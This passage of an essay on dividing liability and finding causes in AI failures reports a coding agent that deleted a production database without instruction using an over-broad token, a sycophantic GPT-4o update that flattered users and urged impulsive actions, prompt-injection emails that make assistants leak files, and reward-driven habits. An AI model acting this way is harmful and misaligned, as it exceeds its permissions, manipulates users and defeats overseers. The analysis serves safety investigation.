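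The formula applies to causes that worked together, so we apply it to each of the leak's two routes separately. The link was sufficient alone, so its contribution is 1. For the assistant's route, we can treat the emails as one cause and reuse the invented weekly probabilities from the discussion of repairs. These were a 0.9 chance that the assistant is vulnerable and a 0.5 chance that each of the three attackers sends an email. A vulnerable assistant has a 0.875 chance of leaking the file, and a planted email has a 0.9 chance of succeeding. The developer's contribution is 0.875/1.775, or 49 per cent, and the attackers' is 51 per cent.

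The company would therefore owe $1 million for its administrator's mistake, the developer about $493,000 and the attackers about $507,000. These payments total $2 million for a loss of $1 million. The client can recover the loss only once, so a court would need another rule to decide who pays less. It could halve every payment, but the company would then pay less for its administrator's mistake because somebody else had also been careless. That is hard to reconcile with Kaiserman's own objection to the pie fallacy.

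Developers would also owe less for a weakness that most of their competitors shared. If only a fifth of assistants had this weakness, a planted email would succeed only a fifth of the time, and the developer's contribution would rise from 49 to 81 per cent.

The main objection to partial liability is that it can leave an innocent victim without full compensation. If the administrator had closed the link and the attackers had vanished, the client would recover only $493,000. Kaiserman answers by treating tort law as corrective justice, in which wrongdoers repair the effects of their own wrongs. On this view, making the developer pay the attackers' part too would charge it for someone else's wrong. This answer is convincing for the rain, which no driver has a duty to prevent, but weaker for the attackers, because part of the developer's duty to the client was to resist people like them.

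### Dividing the damages with the Shapley value

Ferey and Dehez treat the people who caused a harm as players in a game. The value v(S) of a group S is the damage its members would have caused if everyone else had behaved properly. Each party pays its Shapley value, the average amount by which adding it to a group increases the damage.

Their main illustration is an English case from 2001, *Webb v Barclays Bank*. Mrs Webb, who had a weak leg after childhood polio, tripped on her employer's badly kept forecourt. A hospital then negligently advised her to have the leg amputated. The Court of Appeal valued the injury from the fall at £53,945 and the additional harm from the amputation at £112,008. The hospital had no part in the fall, but without the fall Mrs Webb would not have been its patient. In the notation of the game,

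- v(bank) = £53,945
- v(hospital) = £0
- v(bank and hospital) = £165,953.

If the bank arrives first, it adds £53,945 and the hospital adds £112,008. If the hospital arrives first, it adds nothing and the bank adds the whole amount. The averages are £109,949 for the bank and £56,004 for the hospital, to the nearest pound. The bank therefore pays for the fall, and the two split the cost of the amputation equally.

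The court thought the hospital was much more to blame for the amputation and made it pay 75 per cent of that part of the damages. The bank therefore owed £81,947 and the hospital £84,006. Ferey and Dehez show that this division is a weighted Shapley value, which replaces the equal split with one based on fault. It also follows the Restatement's recommended method of separating the parts of the harm that different people caused and then dividing each part according to responsibility.

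Bienvenu and colleagues' objection to linearity doesn't apply here, because sums of money can be added. Ferey and Dehez consider it an advantage that parties who harm two fish farms pay the same total whether a court hears the claims together or separately.

For the leaked file, each party pays its yes-or-no Shapley value times $1 million. The company owes $550,000, the developer $300,000 and each of the three attackers $50,000. If one attacker sent all three emails, that attacker counts as a single player, so the company owes $667,000 and the developer and the attacker owe $167,000 each. The developer then owes $133,000 less, although it made the same mistake and the same emails arrived.

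The division also ignores whether a party could have prevented the harm. Ferey and Dehez describe three firms that pour 50, 30 and 30 units of poison into a pond where 75 units are enough to kill the salmon. The largest polluter pays two thirds and the others pay a sixth each. These are the same proportions as for the company, the developer and the single attacker. But the largest polluter could have saved the salmon by not releasing its poison, whereas the administrator could not have prevented the leak just by closing the link.

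The most obvious objection is that the people who set out to steal the file pay the least. Ferey and Dehez would reply by adding weights for fault, as in *Webb*. This works when harm builds up in stages, but it can go wrong when the harm is overdetermined. Suppose two arsonists light fires that would each have destroyed a $1 million house. The Shapley calculation in effect charges each of them $1 million and then deducts the $1 million counted twice. The weights divide the deduction too, so the more culpable arsonist, with a weight of 3/4, gets $750,000 off and pays $250,000, while the other pays $750,000.

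The same thing happens to the single attacker who sent all three emails:

| Weights for fault | Company | Developer | Attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | $667,000 | $167,000 | $167,000 |
| Company 10%, developer 10%, attacker 80% | $900,000 | $11,000 | $89,000 |

A larger weight gives the attacker more of the charge for the assistant's route, but also most of the deduction. Ferey and Dehez use only equal weights for overdetermined harms.

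Economists also object that dividing a loss can weaken the incentive to prevent it. If either of two firms could prevent a $1 million loss by spending $600,000, but each expects to pay only half the loss, neither has a reason to do so. Van Velthoven and Van Wijck note in *Additive and Non-Additive Risk Factors in Multiple Causation* that such shares tend to be inefficient when causes act jointly. Ferey and Dehez reply that a court could choose whichever fair division creates the best incentives. They call a division fair, or "unobjectionable", if every group pays at least the damage it would have caused alone and at most the damage it added to what the others would have caused.

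No division of the loss from the leak passes this test. The administrator's link would have caused the whole loss alone, so the company must pay at least $1 million. But the link added nothing to the loss the developer and the attackers would have caused without it, so the company must also pay nothing. Ferey and Dehez acknowledge the same contradiction for two fires. Their reply to the economists therefore doesn't help with overdetermined harms.

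### Placing the loss on the cheapest cost avoider

In *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), the legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued that accident law should aim to minimize the combined cost of accidents and of preventing them, as far as justice allows. One way to do this is to place the loss on the "cheapest cost avoider", the party who could have prevented the accident at the lowest cost. That party then has a reason to take any precaution that costs less than the harm it prevents. The choice of party doesn't depend on degrees of causation, and the party chosen need not have behaved badly.

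In the leaked-file example, the attackers could have held back at no cost, but making them liable is useless if nobody can find them. The cheapest complete repair was to close the link and delete the three emails. Only the company could have arranged both, so the rule places the whole loss from this incident on the company.

Calabresi was more interested in kinds of accident than in single incidents, and this can change who the cheapest avoider is. Suppose 100 companies use the same assistant and each receives three planted emails a week. At 1 unit per email, deleting them all costs 300 units a week, while retraining the assistant once costs the developer 10. The developer is the cheapest avoider of leaks through planted emails, and each company is the cheapest avoider of leaks through its own public links. The leak of the file belongs to both categories, so the rule doesn't identify a single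 party.

A common objection is that courts don't know what precautions cost, especially for new technology. In 1972, Calabresi and Jon Hirschoff replied that a court only has to decide which party was in the best position to compare the costs and act on the result. If that is also unclear, Calabresi suggested choosing the party who could most easily pay others to take precautions. A company that buys an AI assistant can bargain with the developer over security, but its clients usually can't. This is a reasonable argument for letting the client recover from the company and leaving the company and the developer to settle the rest by contract.

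### The European Union's Product Liability Directive

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) imposes joint and several liability for defective products and explicitly covers software. It applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. The original text said "after 9 December", so neither the new directive nor the old one covered products released on that day until a correction in May 2026.

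A product is defective if it doesn't provide the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider cybersecurity requirements and whether the product can keep learning after its release. The victim has to prove the defect, the damage and the causal link, but not carelessness. If technical complexity makes this excessively difficult, the court must presume a defect or causal link that the victim has shown to be likely, though the defendant can rebut the presumption.

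Several businesses can be liable for the same defect. They include the manufacturer, the maker of a defective component and, if the manufacturer is outside the EU, the importer and the manufacturer's authorized representative. Anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the manufacturer's control and puts it back on the market counts as a manufacturer too. The victim can recover the whole loss from any liable business. A business that pays can then seek reimbursement from the others, but the directive leaves the division among them to national law.

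A manufacturer's liability to the victim stays the same even if a third party's act or omission also caused the damage, but the victim's own fault can reduce it, even to nothing. If these rules had applied to the crash in *Benavides*, and the court had found the car defective, Tesla would have owed the full compensatory damages rather than 33 per cent. McGee's inattention could have reduced any claim he made himself, but not the claims of the people his car hit.

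The directive would not help the client whose file leaked, because it does not cover the disclosure of a secret. Only natural persons can claim, and only for death, injury (including medically recognized psychological harm), damage to property not used exclusively for work, or the destruction or corruption of data not used for work.

Suppose a planted email made an assistant on somebody's home computer delete their family photographs. If the assistant's weakness to such emails counted as a defect, the owner could claim all the resulting financial losses from the developer, even though an attacker sent the email. If the developer built the assistant on another firm's defective model, that firm could be liable as well. The developer could not defend itself by saying that the weakness appeared after release if a security update within its control would have fixed it. Free, open-source software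 is exempt if nobody developed or supplied it commercially.

In September 2022, the European Commission had also proposed an AI Liability Directive for claims based on fault. It would have allowed courts to order disclosure of evidence about high-risk AI systems and, under certain conditions, to presume that a defendant's fault had caused what the AI system did. In February 2025, the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. A European client suing over a leaked file would therefore depend mainly on its contracts and national law.

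## What should an investigation conclude when several explanations are true?

Safety investigators can report every cause they find, unlike a court, which has to decide who pays even when several parties caused the harm. Many investigators still put one cause above the rest, as in some published accounts of AI failures.

### The sycophantic GPT-4o update

In April 2025, an OpenAI update made GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, noticeably more sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI finished the rollout on 25 April and began restoring the earlier version three days later.

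OpenAI's first explanation, reproduced in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), was that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. Three days later, its *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) listed several training changes that the update had combined, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, better use of memory, and fresher data. OpenAI believes that together these changes weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

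OpenAI also found gaps in testing and review:

- Its standard tests were not broad or deep enough to catch sycophancy, and no test in the launch process tracked it specifically.
- A small number of users tried the update and seemed to like it, but the data from this trial could not show sycophancy in enough detail.
- OpenAI did not explicitly ask its in-house expert testers to look for sycophancy.
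- Some of those testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, and OpenAI launched it anyway because users had responded well.

Users received a sycophantic model because training produced one and OpenAI released it. Changing either would have prevented the harm. Withholding the update is the clearest minimal repair, because it would have worked whatever had gone wrong in training. Adding a test for sycophancy might not have been enough, because the test would have had to detect the problem and OpenAI would have had to treat a bad result as a reason not to launch. OpenAI promised to do that for problems of this kind only after the incident.

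It is harder to say which training changes OpenAI should have left out. Suppose there were only three changes, the feedback reward (F), the memory change (M) and the fresher data (D), and that a model either is sycophantic or isn't. What OpenAI published fits at least four possibilities, and the Chockler–Halpern degrees of responsibility differ in each.

| What was enough to make the model sycophantic | Minimal repair sets | Degree of F | Degree of M | Degree of D |
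|---|---|---|---|---|
| F alone | {F} | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| F with either M or D | {F} and {M, D} | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Any two of the three | {F, M}, {F, D} and {M, D} | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Only all three together | {F}, {M} and {D} | 1 | 1 | 1 |

OpenAI writes that each change looked beneficial individually and may have contributed "when combined". This seems to rule out the first row, unless the tests of the individual changes also failed to measure sycophancy. In that case, the feedback reward could have been enough by itself to cause the failure, and the same gap in testing that let the failure through would have kept anyone from noticing the cause.

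Restoring the old model doesn't show which of the four rows is correct, because it reversed every change at once and would have worked in all of them. OpenAI called its explanation an "early assessment". The company had seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence that it did so broadly.

### The Uber test car

On 18 March 2018, a self-driving car that Uber was testing hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. An operator sat behind the wheel to take over in an emergency. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the last few seconds before the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

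| Seconds before impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| 6 | The operator looked down towards her phone, which was streaming a television show. |
| 5.6 | The car's sensors detected Herzberg. The software classified her as a vehicle, a bicycle and "other", but never as a pedestrian. |
| 1.2 | The software recognized that a collision was imminent but, as designed, did not brake hard. |
| About 1 | The operator looked up. |
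| 0.2 | The software sounded an alert and began planning a gradual slowdown. |
| 0.02 | The operator began to steer away. |

Uber's engineers had not designed the software to account for people crossing outside a crosswalk. The software also discarded an object's movement history whenever it changed the object's classification, so it could not predict where Herzberg was going.

The NTSB named one probable cause, the operator's failure to monitor the road and the driving system because her phone distracted her. It also listed several contributing factors. Uber had assessed risks inadequately, supervised its operators ineffectively and done too little about "automation complacency", people's tendency to stop watching a machine that usually works. Herzberg had crossed outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's transport department had not overseen the testing sufficiently.

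The causal facts give no reason to rank the operator first. The NTSB found that she would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe if she had been paying attention. But other single changes might also have saved Herzberg. Uber's system switched off the Volvo's own emergency braking whenever the system was driving. When Volvo simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movements, its braking avoided the collision in 17 and cut the impact speed to below 10 miles per hour in the other three. According to Fortune (2019), Uber told the NTSB that its revised software would have identified Herzberg and started braking more than four seconds before the impact. If each of these changes would have prevented the death, each missing safeguard was a but-for cause with a degree of responsibility of 1, like the operator's distraction.

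The simulation probably overstates how well Volvo's system would have performed, because it assumed that the sensors worked perfectly. Uber also couldn't have simply left that system on, because its radar used the same frequencies as Uber's and the brakes had no rule for choosing between conflicting commands. After the crash, Uber made Volvo's emergency braking available while its own software was driving.

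The contributing factors partly caused the operator's distraction. The NTSB found that Uber's poor safety culture had created conditions that contributed to it. Uber filmed its operators but rarely checked the recordings, and it had stopped sending a second operator along. This operator had completed the same route 73 times in autonomous mode.

The NTSB's recommendations emphasize different things from its probable cause. Two of the six went to the federal road safety regulator, which the statement of causes doesn't mention. Two went to Arizona, one to an association of state vehicle administrators, and one to Uber. All six concern how companies and governments manage automated car testing. Someone who reads only the probable cause learns about a distracted driver and might miss the changes the NTSB wanted most.

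The NTSB's "probable cause" is not a finding about who should pay damages. The agency states that it does not assign fault or blame, and US law bars its reports as evidence in lawsuits for damages.

### The agent that deleted a database

The AI Incident Database's *Railway API* records that on 24 April 2026 a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, which provides software to car rental businesses. The agent was Cursor, reportedly running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Railway, a cloud provider, hosted the database.

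Abdelwahab, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, gives Railway's account. Three conditions together led to the deletion:

- The agent was trying to fix something unrelated and decided that deletion was a reasonable step. Nobody had told it to delete a database.
- It found an access token on the user's machine that worked for everything in the account.
- Railway's programming interface carried out deletions immediately, while its website allowed 48 hours to undo them.

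PocketOS would not have lost its database that day if any one of these had been absent, so each was a but-for cause with a degree of responsibility of 1. This is joint causation, as in the earlier example of a coding agent that misread a request.

The list depends on which outcome we want to explain. The deletion also made the backups look unavailable, which could help explain a long interruption but not the deletion itself. Permanent data loss would need no explanation, because Railway recovered the data.

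Abdelwahab's title puts the AI first, but Railway repaired its own product. The company extended the 48-hour delay to its programming interface, delayed the deletion of backups and promised to make token access levels clearer. Abdelwahab writes that the problem "can't happen moving forward". That is true of instant deletion through this route, but an agent with too much access could still do other damage.

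The missing delay had already contributed to another loss. In *Postgress volume lost* (2026), a different customer asks Railway to recover data deleted on 13 April, eleven days before the PocketOS incident. A Railway employee replies that the same command deletes data permanently with no grace period. Whether or not an agent sent the command that time, recurrence is a good reason to fix a condition early.

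PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, blamed Railway's permissions and backups as well as the agent. Tom's Hardware thought Railway's post appeared to admit some culpability. But a company can repair a cause without accepting blame, and whether Railway is to blame would also depend on what it should have expected agents to do with its interface.

### The case against a single root cause

Many safety researchers think investigators should stop looking for "the root cause". Richard Cook, a physician who studied accidents, argued in *How Complex Systems Fail* (1998) that a serious accident requires several faults together, each necessary but none sufficient alone. In his view, people call one of them the root cause because they need to blame something specific, not because it explains how the system failed.

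Cook's description fits the Uber crash and the deleted database, where any one of several changes might have prevented the failure, but it doesn't fit the leaked-file example, where no condition was necessary. Reporting one root cause would do even more harm there, because no single repair would have prevented the leak.

In *Engineering a Safer World* (2011), the engineer Nancy Leveson criticizes how investigators trace a chain of events backwards. Every event in the chain has earlier causes, so investigators have to stop somewhere, and they often stop at a person who is easy to blame or where their information runs out. In the Uber case, they could stop at the operator's phone, at Uber's decision to use one operator, or at Arizona's decision not to require a safety plan. Leveson recommends asking instead why the controls at every level, from the operator to the regulator, failed to keep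 the system safe.

Peerally, Carr and colleagues (2017) make a similar case about hospitals in *The Problem with Root Cause Analysis*. They argue that the name encourages investigators to look for one cause, or a few. They also criticize hospitals for studying incidents one at a time and for often responding with weak measures, such as more training or reminders, when a redesign would work better.

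The usual reply is that nobody can act on everything. The NTSB listed 19 findings about the Uber crash, and a regulator with a limited budget needs to know where to start. Congress also requires the NTSB to determine probable causes. Illari and colleagues' obesity example supports this reply.

This is a good argument for ranking repairs, but not for naming one root cause. The NTSB ranked a cause first and then aimed its recommendations elsewhere, so the two tasks are separate. Investigators can rank repairs by costs and benefits without claiming that the highest-priority condition contributed most to the accident.

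METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, still uses the phrase "root cause" in calling for independent investigations when AI agents misbehave. According to The Decoder, one question METR wants answered is whether the developer's planned countermeasures would reliably address the causes. That question makes sense however many causes there are, because it is about whether a set of repairs would work. METR also accepts that a full investigation could take weeks or months, and suggests narrower ones first to establish the basic facts.

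### A flawed reward or a badly learned goal?

METR also wants investigators to ask whether specific training runs reinforced the misbehaviour. Alignment researchers, who study how to make AI systems do what people intend, often sort the answers into two kinds. Either the developers rewarded the wrong behaviour, or they rewarded the right behaviour but the model learned a goal that made it misbehave in new situations.

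*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) contains the best-known version of this division. "Outer alignment" means that the training objective matches what the developers want. "Inner alignment" means that the goal a trained model pursues matches the training objective.

In some cases the division does show what to change. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent to play a video game, rewarding it for reaching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the far right of the level. When the researchers put it elsewhere, the agent often ran past it to the right-hand end. The reward was correct, and adding a penalty for reaching the end without the coin would have changed nothing, because that situation never arose in training. The researchers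 had to vary the coin's position, and doing so in even a small proportion of the training levels helped.

A case described in OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) is harder to classify. OpenAI's models began to mention goblins, gremlins and other creatures far too often. In 76.2 per cent of the datasets that OpenAI checked, the reward used to train ChatGPT's "Nerdy" personality tended to favour answers that mentioned goblins or gremlins. Nerdy answers made up 2.5 per cent of ChatGPT's responses but contained 66.7 per cent of the mentions of goblins, so they mentioned goblins at about 78 times the rate of other answers.

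The flawed reward explains the goblins in Nerdy answers. But the habit also spread to answers without that personality, where the reward did not apply. During training, mentions of the creatures rose by nearly the same proportion with and without the Nerdy instructions. The flawed reward and the spread both caused the goblins in these other answers, which would have been free of the habit if either OpenAI had not rewarded mentions of the creatures or training had kept the habit within the Nerdy personality.

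Removing the reward may no longer be enough once a habit has entered the training examples. OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, and mentions of goblins and gremlins fell in the model then in use. But they rose again in GPT-5.5, which never launched with that personality. GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI understood the problem, and its training examples included many with such mentions. OpenAI removed the reward and filtered the examples, but it doesn't report how much the reward and the examples each contributed to the rise in GPT-5.5.

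Researchers disagree about what the two categories mean in such cases. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Rohin Shah, Vikrant Varma and colleagues, 2022) reserves the term in its title for models trained with correct feedback. The goblins don't meet that definition, because the feedback was wrong. This gives the failure a single label, but it doesn't show that changing the reward was the only way to fix it.

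Hubinger's *Clarifying Inner Alignment Terminology* (2020) calls an objective outer aligned if every model that performed optimally on it, given perfect training and unlimited data, would be trying to do what people want. An objective can fail this test and the actual model can also fail to learn that objective, so one system can have both problems.

In *Inner and Outer Alignment Decompose One Hard Problem Into Two Extremely Hard Problems* (2022), Alex Turner objects to the division itself. Turner argues that a reward is a tool for shaping how a model thinks, and that it could produce a well-behaved model even if it states what the developers want imperfectly. On this view, developers don't need to perfect the reward first and then make the model adopt it as a goal. An investigator who accepts this would ask which behaviour the reward strengthened, in which situations, and what would have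 strengthened better behaviour.

The division is still useful as a list of places to look. If the training records show that the reward favoured the bad behaviour, collecting more examples and scoring them with the same reward probably won't help. If the reward was right wherever anyone checked it, the next step is to examine which situations were missing from training. But evidence for one explanation doesn't count against the other.

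### Looking inside the model

Examining the network itself may not settle such questions. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to find the parts of a neural network that produce a behaviour and work out what those parts compute, but their methods can also yield several explanations of the same behaviour.

Méloux, Maniu and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*. They trained networks on simple logical tasks and kept them small enough to list every candidate explanation. In one approach, they looked for a part of the network that reproduced its output, known as a circuit, and then interpreted it. In the other, they started from a possible algorithm and looked for parts of the network that behaved like its steps. Neither approach gave a unique answer. With the first, several circuits could reproduce the behaviour, and one circuit could have several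 interpretations. With the second, several algorithms could match the network, and one algorithm could match different parts of it.

Suppose a network outputs 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. Its algorithm might be "at least one input is 1, but not both", or "the first is 1 and the second is not, or the reverse". Both give the right output for every input, so testing the outputs can't show which one the network uses. Méloux and colleagues found that even common tests of a network's internal workings can fail to distinguish between such algorithms.

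They question whether an explanation has to be unique. It may be enough that it lets people predict and change the network's behaviour. This seems right for someone repairing a failure, provided the rival explanations imply the same repair. If they don't, the investigator has to try the repairs.

Backup components create a different problem. In *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), Kevin Wang, Alexandre Variengien and colleagues studied how GPT-2 small, an early language model, works out who received a drink in a sentence about John and Mary. They found components that copied the right name into the answer. When they disabled these, other components that had previously done little took over much of the copying. In *The Hydra Effect* (2023), McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues found similar compensation between whole layers of a larger model.

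This is preemption, and the backup corresponds to Billy's rock. Removing one component at a time may change almost nothing, so a tester could wrongly conclude that the main component did nothing. The modified Halpern–Pearl definition avoids this mistake by letting the tester hold the backup at its actual, nearly idle value while removing the main component. Interpretability researchers do something similar when they measure a component's "direct effect".

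To stop a harmful behaviour, however, a developer would have to disable both components, because disabling only the main one would bring the backup into action. An investigator should therefore report that the main component produced the behaviour and that disabling it alone would not stop it.

### When nobody can tell the explanations apart

When the evidence can't narrow the possibilities to a single causal model, investigators can still report what the remaining models have in common. If the four rows in the table for GPT-4o were the only possibilities, investigators could conclude that the feedback reward was a cause, with a degree of responsibility between 1/2 and 1. They couldn't say whether the memory change was a cause, because its degree could be anywhere from 0 to 1.

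Some repairs would also have prevented the sycophancy in all four rows, such as leaving out both the feedback reward and the memory change, or both the feedback reward and the fresher data. But if leaving out the feedback reward would have been enough by itself, OpenAI would have given up another improvement for nothing.

The investigators can also say what evidence would decide the matter. OpenAI could train three more versions of the model: one with only the feedback reward, one with only the memory change and the fresher data, and one with the feedback reward and the memory change. The expected pattern of results is different for each row.

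| What was enough | F only | M and D | F and M |
|---|---|---|---|
| F alone | Sycophantic | Not | Sycophantic |
| F with either M or D | Not | Not | Sycophantic |
| Any two of the three | Not | Sycophantic | Sycophantic |
| Only all three together | Not | Not | Not |

Real training would be more complicated, since sycophancy comes in degrees and the update included other changes. If training the extra versions is too expensive, OpenAI could report that the feedback reward probably contributed, and that it doesn't know whether removing that reward alone would have prevented the sycophancy.
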